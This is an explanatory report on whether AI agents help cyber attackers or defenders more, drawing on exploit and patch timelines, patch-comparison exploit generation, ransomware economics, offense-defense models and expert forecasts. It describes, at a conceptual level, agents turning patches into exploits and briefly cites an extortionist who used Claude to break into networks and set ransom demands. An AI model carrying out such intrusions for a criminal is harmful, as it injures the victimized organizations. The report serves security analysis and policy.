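# Whether AI agents favor cyber attackers or defenders: the evidence from exploit timelines, patching and ransomware

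## Flaws, exploits, patches and the time between them

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program that lets someone do things they shouldn't be able to do, such as read another user's files or run commands on another company's server. When the program's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a corrected version, called a patch. Once the flaw is public, attackers try to exploit it on machines that still run the old version, while the owners of those machines try to install the patch. Both sides now use language models that can work for hours with little human help, and it is an open question whether these models speed up one side more than the other.

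The dates of disclosures, patches and first recorded attacks offer one way to judge whether AI favors attackers or defenders. They are useful because attackers do not publish their budgets and defenders rarely know what they prevented. If AI gives one side a lead, some of the gaps between those dates should shrink faster than others. Governments already consider these gaps when they make rules. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to patch high-risk flaws rapidly and let lower-risk ones wait. In announcing the order, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and an attack.

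### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a few thousand companies run the same file-transfer server. A programmer introduces a flaw in a routine update on 3 March 2023, and nobody notices for almost three years. A security researcher finds it on 12 January 2026 and reports it privately on 15 January to the vendor, the company that makes the program. The vendor publicly discloses the flaw on 10 February, when it releases a patch with a short advisory.

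On 12 February the flaw's CVE record appears. A CVE is a public identifier that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same number. An authorized body, often the vendor, reserves the number and later publishes the record with a description and at least one reference.

On 14 February somebody posts a proof of concept, code that demonstrates the flaw, for instance by crashing the server. On 16 February a criminal attacks a company that has not patched, using a working exploit, a program or procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. Nobody notices the attack, but two days later a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers put online to attract attacks, records the same exploit. CISA adds the flaw to its public list of exploited flaws on 25 February. By 6 March the owners of half the servers have installed the patch, and some of the others never will.

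| Statistic | Starts | Ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | Report to vendor, 15 January | Patch, 10 February | 26 days |
| Time-to-exploit, dated by public code | CVE record, 12 February | Proof of concept, 14 February | 2 days |
| Time-to-exploit, dated by first detection | CVE record, 12 February | Honeypot, 18 February | 6 days |
| Time-to-exploit, dated by CISA's list | CVE record, 12 February | Listing, 25 February | 13 days |
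| Patch to first observed exploitation | Patch, 10 February | Honeypot, 18 February | 8 days |
| Patch half-life | Patch, 10 February | Half of servers patched, 6 March | 24 days |

Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. Three rows of the table are labeled time-to-exploit, and their values for the same flaw range from 2 to 13 days. None gives the true figure of 4 days, because nobody saw the first attack.

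All of these methods are in use. *State of Exploitation 2026*, by the security firm VulnCheck (2026), uses the CVE publication date as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, counts from the publication date in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest trace of an exploit in any of its sources, including proof-of-concept code. Its makers acknowledge that such code is not the same as a weaponized exploit. *Think Fast*, from the security firm Mandiant (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), counts from the release of the patch. It describes its figures as conservative because the date of a first attack often stays private.

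*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's national incident response center, distinguishes between the intervals and uses "time to exploit" for yet another one, which starts at the earliest date on which anyone is recorded as knowing of the flaw. By that definition, the time to exploit here would be 37 days.

Their results depend heavily on what counts as the date of exploitation. In their first measurement, one collector recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and this mistake produced 40% of all exploitation dates. Correcting it cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Even in the final data, 2,401 of 3,756 exploitation dates are only the day a catalog listed the flaw, while 875 are first-hand detections by honeypots and similar sensors. CISA's catalog listed 287 flaws on the day it opened in November 2021,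 so that date does not show when each was first exploited. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and European product-security law, plots time-to-exploit by both methods, and the series based on exploit code crosses each threshold earlier.

A few flaws that go years without an exploit can raise the mean time to exploit far above the typical time. A 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 days until someone published exploit code for a flaw.

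### Zero-days, n-days and the two lists

Suppose the criminal had found the flaw independently and struck on 2 February, eight days before the patch. Patching faster could not have helped, because there was nothing to install. The flaw would then be a zero-day, which is one that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has a fix. The time-to-exploit would be minus ten days, counted from the CVE record. The flaw as first described is an n-day, because it was exploited after disclosure and patch. The *n* stands for the number of days since. Only n-days involve a race between exploit and patch. Defenders facing a zero-day have to find the flaw first or limit what an intruder can do once inside.

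A negative time-to-exploit is not quite the same as a zero-day, though. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), by Google's threat analysts, counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. An attack on 11 February, after the patch but before the CVE record, would not meet that definition, but the Zero Day Clock would still flag it as a zero-day. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, applies the term to any flaw without a released patch, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

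Two lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, supply many of the dates. CISA keeps one of them because attackers use so few flaws. According to *BOD 22-01*, an earlier CISA directive to federal agencies, they had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws in data going back to 2019. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, usually a vendor's update, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An attempt counts as exploitation, even against a honeypot, but a scan for vulnerable machines or a proof of concept does not.

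VulnCheck's list is wider than CISA's. According to its *Coverage Criteria*, the list includes any flaw whose exploitation has been publicly reported or detected by the firm's own sensors, even if no patch exists. If the flaw has no CVE number, VulnCheck contacts the responsible vendor or assigns one itself. In 2025 VulnCheck added 884 flaws from 518 vendors, while CISA added 245 from 99. Claims about "known exploited vulnerabilities" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list they use.

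The basic measure for defenders is the survival curve, the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched at each time after a starting date. The patch half-life is the time it takes that curve to fall to 50%, so it doesn't show how many systems stay unpatched long afterward. Two flaws can both have a half-life of 24 days, yet a year later one is nearly gone while the other remains on a fifth of all machines. Patches are also installed in stages. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

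### How a patch gives the flaw away

A patch also reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them and see what changed. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes how to use this comparison to find an input that is unsafe in the old version but safe in the patched one. Many flaws are missing checks, which let the program accept input it should refuse. The patch adds the check, and its position shows where the flaw is. An input that the new version refuses is then a good candidate for one that breaks the old version.

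"Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" (2008) describes a method that compares a program with its patched version and automatically generates an exploit for the flaw the patch fixes. It worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes per exploit, long before language models could write code. The method covered only flaws that a vendor fixes by adding a check on the program's input, and the paper's definition of an exploit included inputs that merely crash the program. Still, the paper advised treating anyone who has received a patch as someone who has an exploit. If a vendor releases a patch in stages, the first recipients gain an advantage over everyone still waiting for it.

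For most flaws, the comparison remained slow and required scarce specialists. Xiao and colleagues, who call the patch a "roadmap to the bug", say this slowness gave defenders time. With open-source software, the corrected code can be public before the patch is released. For the Firefox fixes they studied, the median time between the fix and the release that carried it to users was 19 days. Withholding a patch doesn't solve the problem, because every user stays exposed to whoever finds the flaw next.

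### Where an AI agent could step in

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The agents in Xiao and colleagues' experiments had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. They received the patch and a test machine running the vulnerable version, and could write code, run it, see whether the target crashed, and try again. Some agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

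Besides writing the exploit, an attacker has to find machines that run the vulnerable program, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, which also takes time and resources. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to speed up reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. They also expect agents to help vendors find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them.

*SoK* divides a repair into locating the flaw in the code, generating a patch, and validating that the patch closes the hole. An agent could attempt each step, which in the invented case might shorten the 26 days between the report and the patch. It would not by itself shorten the 24 days that the owners took to patch half the servers. Much of that delay has little to do with code. Industrial control systems and medical devices, for example, often have fixed maintenance windows or guarantees of uninterrupted service.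 An agent could also do some of the testing and installation, provided the owner lets it change a working server.

### Ransomware and the other ways in

Ransomware damage is easier to measure in money than the damage from any other kind of attack. A criminal group first gets into a company's systems (initial access), then tries to take over the account of a domain administrator, which controls most computers in an organization's Windows network. It then encrypts the company's files and demands payment for the key. The group's income is the number of victims, times the share who pay (the payment rate), times the average payment.

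Backups let victims restore their data without paying, so ransomware groups attack the backups too. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly review of its investigations, describes victims left with the choice to "pay or rebuild" (Kutscher, 2026). Other groups steal data and threaten to publish it, without encrypting anything. In September 2025, someone claiming to belong to the extortion brand CL0P emailed executives at many organizations about data stolen from their Oracle business software. According to Charrier and colleagues, the thief had been exploiting a zero-day since at least 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

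Exploiting a flaw is only one way to get a foothold. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, according to Kutscher. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11% and email phishing for 6%. SecurityWeek gives 9% for stolen credentials from the same data. In ransomware cases, the most common way in was a prior compromise, at 30%, meaning that somebody else had already broken in and handed over the access. Faster exploits may help that other intruder, or may not matter if the original break-in began with a malicious advertisement. Even perfect patching would not stop an attacker who persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password.

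### Speed, volume and damage

The offense-defense balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) also includes value, comparing the value of offensive operations minus their costs with the value of defensive operations minus theirs. The difference matters in Slayton's main case, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on the same paper, concludes that Stuxnet, though famous as a technical feat, probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little.

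Scholars disagree on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sets that dispute aside and examines only how AI might shift the current balance. The dates of exploits and patches can help answer this narrower question, but faster attacks do not necessarily mean more attacks, and more attacks do not necessarily cause more damage.

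To start with speed, suppose the owners of the invented server patch at a steady rate, so that the number of unpatched machines halves every 24 days. On 16 February, six days after the patch, about 84% of the servers are still open to attack. With an AI agent, the criminal might have been ready on day one, when 97% are still open. The attack would then come six times as fast and find about 15% more targets.

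The date of the first attack on a flaw can be a poor guide to when most of the attacks come. In a 2012 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Bilge and Dumitraş examined records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

The damage from a break-in depends on what the attackers do afterward. A gang that breaks into a thousand networks may have enough staff to extort only twenty companies, so a tenfold rise in break-ins would barely change its income unless agents also took over the later work. One quiet intrusion at a supplier can do more damage than all thousand of those break-ins. CISA counts an attempt against a honeypot as exploitation, so a flaw can be added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities even if it has had no victims.

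## Arguments and expert forecasts about which side gains

Experts disagreed about whether computer networks favor attackers long before language models could write exploits. Most arguments about AI are the same arguments with a new premise about cost. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit or repairing a program used to take skilled people days or weeks, and an agent can now do part of that work for the price of the computing time. Which side gains then depends on which side had the greater shortage of skilled people, and on how much of each side's work an agent can't do.

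### One flaw against all of them

The oldest argument for offense is that attackers should usually win because they need only one flaw to get into a company, and a company has more flaws than it can close. By this argument, AI should add to their advantage by letting them try more of the flaws. According to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by the US National Academies, this imbalance has historically favored attackers.

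To see how harsh the rule would be, suppose a company has 100 flaws and independently closes each one with a probability of 99%. The chance that it has closed them all is only 37%. At 90% per flaw, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. If attackers really tried every flaw, a company that patched 90% of its flaws would be hardly safer than one that patched none. Researchers could test this with patching and breach records from enough companies.

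This is probably not true today. Attackers have used fewer than 4% of known flaws, by CISA's count, so closing the right few removes much of the danger. Some notable attacks also needed several different exploits, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Once inside a network, the intruder, rather than the defender, has to avoid every mistake. An intruder who must take ten steps, with a 90% chance of escaping notice at each, has a 35% chance of finishing unseen. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage in detection eventually, because they control every part of their own network and can record what happens on it.

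Both asymmetries exist without AI and will persist. AI changes how many flaws attackers can try and how closely defenders can watch, but the argument alone doesn't show which of those grows faster.

### Trial and error

Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, and attackers should be able to use an unreliable agent before defenders can. An attacker can test an exploit by running it and loses little if it fails. An agent that writes a working exploit only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one in fifty independent tries. A hospital can't test patches by installing one after another until one works, because a patch has to close the hole without breaking anything else, and a bad one can stop the hospital's computers.

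The National Academies say AI can reduce the steps and time needed for reconnaissance, finding flaws and tricking employees. They consider checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches harder to speed up, because these tasks involve several teams and a careless step can interrupt the organization's work.

If this argument is right, the time from disclosure to exploit should fall quickly while the patch half-life barely changes. The time vendors take to write a patch should also fall, because they can test it on their own machines before releasing it. If the patch half-life fell as fast as the time to exploit, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

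However, attackers can fail repeatedly at little risk only on a copy of the target, because a failed attempt on a company's live network may set off an alarm. Plenty of defensive work also tolerates mistakes. An agent that lists which machines run which software can make occasional errors without breaking anything, and Murphy and Stone think such lists are among the more useful things AI could give defenders. The argument is strongest for changes to working systems. Even there, it applies only until agents make so few mistakes, or automated tests catch so many, that owners allow automatic patching.

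### Too few attackers

Many companies have weak defenses, yet most escape serious attack. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. They argue that weakly defended companies escape because skilled attackers are scarce and choose the most profitable targets. A company that hasn't been attacked then sees no reason to spend more on security, and until now that has often been a reasonable choice.

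Allodi and Massacci make a similar argument about exploits in their model of the "work-averse attacker". Writing a new exploit takes a lot of work, however many targets it is used on, so attackers who already have one that works put off writing the next. That would help explain why attackers exploit so few flaws.

Suppose, hypothetically, that breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and has a 5% chance of leading to a $40,000 payment. The expected return is only $2,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If an agent can do the same work for $500, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed.

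Murphy and Stone think AI will lower the cost of an attack by taking over decisions that a person had to make during it. They also expect AI to let people without technical training carry out attacks and to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators recognize groups partly by the tools they reuse and the hours they keep, but an agent can write new tools and work around the clock. These predictions depend on criminals being able to get a capable model that will follow their instructions, which Murphy and Stone take as given.

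The link between break-ins and income is weaker. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files in 2017, reached hundreds of thousands of computers without anyone directing it. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion and the ransom collected at only about $250,000. The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and its purpose is still unclear, so it may be a poor guide to criminals who want money.

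If a shortage of skilled labor has been holding attackers back, AI agents should raise the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use well above 4%, and more of the victims should be firms that were once too small or obscure to be worth attacking. If the same groups only attack the same kinds of victims a few days sooner, the shortage was not what held them back.

Murphy and Stone's argument is mainly about the transition. They expect slow companies to invest after they have been harmed, but replacing old systems can take years, and a sudden wave of attacks would leave many companies competing for the same few security specialists.

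### Searching the code first

Arguments that agents favor defenders start with the vendor, which has the source code and can search it for flaws before anyone else has the program. A flaw found at that stage never gets a CVE number and leaves no patch for attackers to study. If both sides have equally good agents, the side that searches first should win. Murphy and Stone accept this for the long run and expect AI review to reduce flaws per line of new code. In 2025 they doubted that it would help much soon, because most of the code in use is old and AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

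If vendors are getting ahead, fewer flaws should be zero-days when they become public. Anthropic created something close to a test of this in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave a group of large US organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any public model of the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws these organizations disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

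Relative to the Chinese firms, the organizations with access more than doubled their disclosures, by about 36 flaws per firm per month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the fall was in zero-days.

Mosk interprets the pattern as consistent with defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. That may be right, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same, the share exploited halves. The fall in that share is therefore weak evidence that attackers lost flaws they would otherwise have used. It is better evidence that the increase in disclosures did not give attackers more usable flaws, at least in the first few months. Outsiders also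 had no access to the model, so the pattern reflects a head start for defenders and can't show what happens when both sides have the same model.

Defenders can also point out that a vendor writes a patch once and every customer can install it, while an attacker has to break into each network separately. A dollar of AI labor should therefore achieve more at a vendor than in a criminal gang, and it may help other vendors too. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing organizations' code turned elsewhere once the project began. Their reports of flaws in that code fell by 57%, while their reports to other vendors rose roughly 2.5-fold.

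The argument depends on the customers installing the patch, which Mosk could not observe. If it is right, defenders gain most where software updates itself, as browsers do, and least where each owner has to act. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many products contain. Murphy and Stone write that web servers got the simple fix quickly, while owners of industrial control systems and firewalls waited weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products, and never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

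A fix can also show attackers where to look for similar flaws. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state attackers were using a similar flaw that had no patch.

### When the flaws start to run out

The most ambitious argument that AI favors defenders is that software flaws may run out. A given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and each one the vendor fixes is permanently removed. If AI lets vendors find most of the flaws, attackers will find few new ones, however good their own agents are.

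Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, put this idea into a formula. A program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. Any flaw the attackers find has a chance of *D*/*N* of being one the defender has found too, in which case it is useless as a zero-day. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers have is therefore

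*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither side's effort exceeds what is needed to find all *N*. Suppose the file-transfer server from the invented example has 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender also has a given one | Flaws only the attackers have |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |
| 40 | 40% | 24 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
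| 80 | 80% | 16 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

If attackers and defenders each independently find 20 of 100 flaws, attackers will hold an average of 16 that defenders have missed. If AI doubles what both sides find, to 40 flaws each, attackers will hold 24 that defenders have missed. If AI quadruples it, to 80 each, the number is back at 16, and further equal gains shrink it toward zero. When both sides search little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. As both search more, defenders eventually miss few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a border wall, which is worth far more than twice as much when it covers the whole border as when it covers half.

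By the same formula, to expect one flaw that the defender lacks, an attacker must find 2 flaws if the defender has found 50, 10 if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. The attack spending needed to offset a dollar of defense therefore depends on how much the defender has already spent, whereas some older definitions of the offense-defense balance treat it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to one of defense.

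Vendors and attackers may not put in equal effort. If a vendor with a head start finds 80 of 100 flaws and attackers find 20, the attackers are left with 4 that the vendor has not already found. A company that neglects its own software might have the reverse numbers, which would leave attackers with 64. Differences between organizations can therefore matter more than how capable AI is in general.

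How far the formula applies to real software depends on its assumptions, several of which Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss. One is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but two agents built on similar models may well notice the same flaws. Suppose that both sides' agents can recognize only the same 50 of the 100 flaws, and each side finds 40 of those. The attackers then have 8 flaws to themselves, compared with 24 in the table, so this kind of overlap favors the defender. But language models are partly random, and two runs of one model on the same code can turn up different flaws, which can reduce the overlap.

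Evidence from before language models suggests that attackers and defenders find mostly different flaws. Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws defenders were finding, so defenders' searches did little to reduce the flaws available to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery, by the RAND Corporation in 2017, supports this claim but does not settle it. Their own formula matches Rescorla's conclusion only when defenders find a small share of the flaws, since finding 10 of 100 removes a tenth of what attackers can find, while finding 90 removes nine tenths.

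Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose each monthly release brings 10 new flaws and the vendor finds a fifth of the existing ones every month. The number of undiscovered flaws settles at 50. If AI helps programmers write so much code that each release brings 30 new flaws, the number settles at 150. For the flaws to run out, AI has to speed up their discovery more than their creation. Murphy and Stone take no position on whether code will become safe enough to offset the increase in its volume.

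The formula also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That is fair for its intended purpose, counting zero-days. But every patch to released software reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers can use that flaw against customers who haven't yet installed the patch. A full estimate has to include these known flaws as well as zero-days, because customers can still be attacked through them even when the vendor finds unknown flaws before attackers do.

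The clearest sign that flaws were running out would be separate teams reporting the same flaw more and more often. Newly found flaws should also be younger, because old code would have few left. A growing number of discoveries doesn't show that flaws are running out, because the formula predicts it in both the early stage, when attackers gain, and the later one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because more effort spent searching for flaws favors attackers at first, while more overlap between the flaws each side finds favors defenders. They concluded that defense wins in the long run if tools become good enough to find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appear.

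### Skill and organization

In a paper on the offense-defense balance, Slayton argues that there is no single balance to forecast. In Slayton's account, the cost of an operation depends mainly on how well an organization can build and run complicated technology. Attackers have done well largely because many defenders manage their systems badly and because breaking in is often a simpler goal than keeping everything running. The balance therefore exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and the same tool can shift it in opposite directions for two companies.

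The breach at the credit bureau Equifax shows how little this can have to do with technology. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, managers passed the warning around, and within days the staff thought they had patched everything, but they had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

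An agent that kept an inventory of the company's software would probably have found the forgotten application, as Murphy and Stone argue. But Equifax had known about the problem for years. An internal audit had recommended keeping an accurate inventory and installing automatic patching tools, and Equifax had done neither. At the time of the attack, its security and operations teams reported to different executives and communicated poorly. Cheaper tools help a company that wants to do this work but can't afford it, though it is less clear that they help one that, like Equifax, didn't act on written advice.

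Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI can replace good organization or only add to it. If AI can replace it, the worst-run companies should gain the most, because they have the most room to improve. Otherwise, the gap between them and the best-run companies should widen, and average patching times won't show this. Murphy and Stone expect the gap to widen. In their view, large technology firms can quickly turn new research into better defenses, while other companies benefit mainly from the patches those firms send them.

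### Forecasts

In most of the forecasts, attackers gain first. The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term by shortening stages of an attack and lowering the skill required. They think defenders may gain the advantage in the longer term if investment and coordination continue. Their consultation gives no dates for either period and makes no formal findings. They base the near-term forecast mostly on reasoning about which work is easy to speed up, and they acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in this field.

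A survey of 111 experts from several areas of national security on AI's risks and uses, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, had similar results. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also said it would "very likely" improve every defensive capability the survey asked about, including finding flaws, analyzing malicious software and responding to attacks.

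The two answers are consistent if both sides improve but attackers improve sooner. Respondents saw slow responses and the law as the main obstacles, and the institute concludes that the bottleneck is deploying defenses at scale rather than the technology. These are the opinions of people who work on national security in general, and 57% is a small majority.

Security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier are more alarmed about the near term. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), they warn that attacks could outrun society's ability to handle them and that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch. They rely on events from the summer of 2025. In several of these, companies and contest teams searched for flaws to get them fixed. Google, for example, found dozens in open-source software. Such cases show that agents had become capable,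 which matters to both sides. The essay's better evidence for an advantage to attackers is its criminal cases, including that of an extortionist who used Claude to break into networks and decide how much money to demand.

Adkins and colleagues also describe four overlapping phases in which defense might catch up. Agents first make flaw researchers more productive, and companies then turn that research into a routine service. Later, software makers use agents during development to find and repair flaws before release. In the last phase, customers find and patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. That would remove one of the delays in fixing a flaw, but it raises the question of who is liable when a customer's patch breaks something. They call all of this speculation and attach no dates to it.

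In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Caleb Withers finds that AI has historically helped defenders, who could use it to quickly scale up their response to new threats, but warns that future models could disproportionately empower attackers. This history gives some reason to doubt that attackers always gain first from a new tool, though the systems involved were much weaker than today's agents.

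Most forecasts of an early advantage for attackers rely on the same two claims, that agents speed up finding and exploiting flaws and that organizations are slow to put defenses in place, so the forecasts are not fully independent. If agents turned out to be good at installing patches safely, and owners let them, most of these forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

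## Measured time from disclosure to first exploitation

Forecasters who expect attackers to benefit first usually assume that AI will shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. Security firms publish several measures of this interval, and almost all of them have fallen since 2018. But most of the fall in the best-known measure came before AI agents could do much of the work of exploitation, and some of the fall in the others probably reflects changes in record-keeping.

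### The main series

The longest series comes from Mandiant, now part of Google, which averages the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of one of Mandiant's studies, gives an average of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. The study itself covered 246 exploited flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022. Their average was 32 days, compared with 5 days for 138 flaws disclosed in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of −1 day for 2024. Kutscher estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

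Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, measures the time from a flaw's publication until CISA adds it to its list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also starts at publication but ends at the earliest evidence of exploitation from any source. The Zero Day Clock shows the sharpest fall, from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. That figure comes from *Zero Day Clock*, a critical review by Jericho, who works on VulnDB, a commercial database of flaws.

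| Series | Sample | Starts | Ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Flaws it tracked as exploited (246 for 2021–22, 138 for 2023) | Patch | First known attack | Mean: 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020–early 2021), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7 | Flaws on CISA's list | Publication | CISA's listing | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025). Mean: 61.0, then 28.5 |
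| VulnCheck | Flaws newly added to its own list (884 in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026) | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median: 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | About 3,500 pairs of a flaw and an exploit | CVE publication | Earliest exploit date in its sources | From 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years |

For 2025, Rapid7's median is 5 days and VulnCheck's is 120, although both count from publication. They differ mainly because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck adds flaws of any age from many sources, and more than a third of its 2025 additions were over a year old. The medians are therefore not comparable between the two series, and only the trend within each one is evidence about attackers.

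A shorter interval in Rapid7's data may not mean that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. The interval ends when CISA lists the flaw, so CISA could shorten it by processing reports faster. Rapid7's mean also fell much more than its median, from 61.0 to 28.5 days, which suggests that a few very late listings made up much of the 2024 average.

### How zero-days pull the mean below zero

Patching still matters despite the average of −7 days, because that average combines zero-days with n-days, and timely patching still works for n-days.

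The mean time from patch to first exploitation can shift more when investigators discover earlier attacks than when attackers write exploits faster. Suppose attackers exploit six flaws 20 days before the patch and four flaws 10 days after it. The mean is −8 days, yet a company that patches within a week is safe from attacks on the last four. If attackers cut the delay on those four from 10 days to one, the mean falls to −11.6. If the delay instead stays at 10 days, but investigators discover that one of the six zero-days was first exploited 120 days before the patch, the mean falls to −18.

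Zero-days have consistently made up most of Mandiant's samples. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers struck after the patch for 42% of the flaws from 2018 and 2019, so the other 58% were zero-days. SC Media reports that the zero-day share was about six in ten for 2020–22 and seven in ten for 2023, and that Mandiant attributed the rise to both more zero-day attacks and better detection of them. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post by Google's community manager, matthewnichols (2024), lists 97 zero-days and 41 n-days for 2023, excluding products that were no longer supported. The Five Eyes countries' security agencies saw a similar change. Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes them as saying that most of the top exploited flaws in 2023 began as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022.

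The rise in the zero-day share can't explain the whole fall in the average. Between 2018–19 and 2021–22, the average halved from 63 to 32 days while the share hardly changed. The average then fell by another 27 days as the share rose by about ten percentage points. The rise in share could explain that drop by itself only if attackers exploited the typical zero-day about 270 days earlier, relative to its patch, than the typical n-day. That is a large gap, so either attackers began exploiting n-days faster or the recorded lead on zero-days grew.

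There is some evidence that attackers began exploiting n-days sooner, but it depends on how the 2018–19 figures are read. Of the 41 n-days in the 2023 sample, attackers exploited 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. For 2018–19, Metrick and colleagues give 12% within the first week and another 15% within the first month, but their wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of the n-days alone or of the whole sample, zero-days included. If they are percentages of the n-days alone, the share exploited within a month roughly doubled, from 27% to 56%. If they are percentages of the whole sample, the n-day shares for 2018–19 were about 29% within a week and 64% within a month, and exploitation did not get faster.

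### VulnCheck's first half of 2026

VulnCheck's figures are more useful for judging AI agents because they extend into 2026 and include a breakdown by age. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, a third less than in 2025, and VulnCheck concludes that flaws are reaching its list "much faster overall". Over the same period, the share that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

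The breakdown helps explain how both can be true.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The top two rows add up to the share exploited within a month of publication, which barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the additions were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old. A defender who patches everything within a month would have seen almost no difference.

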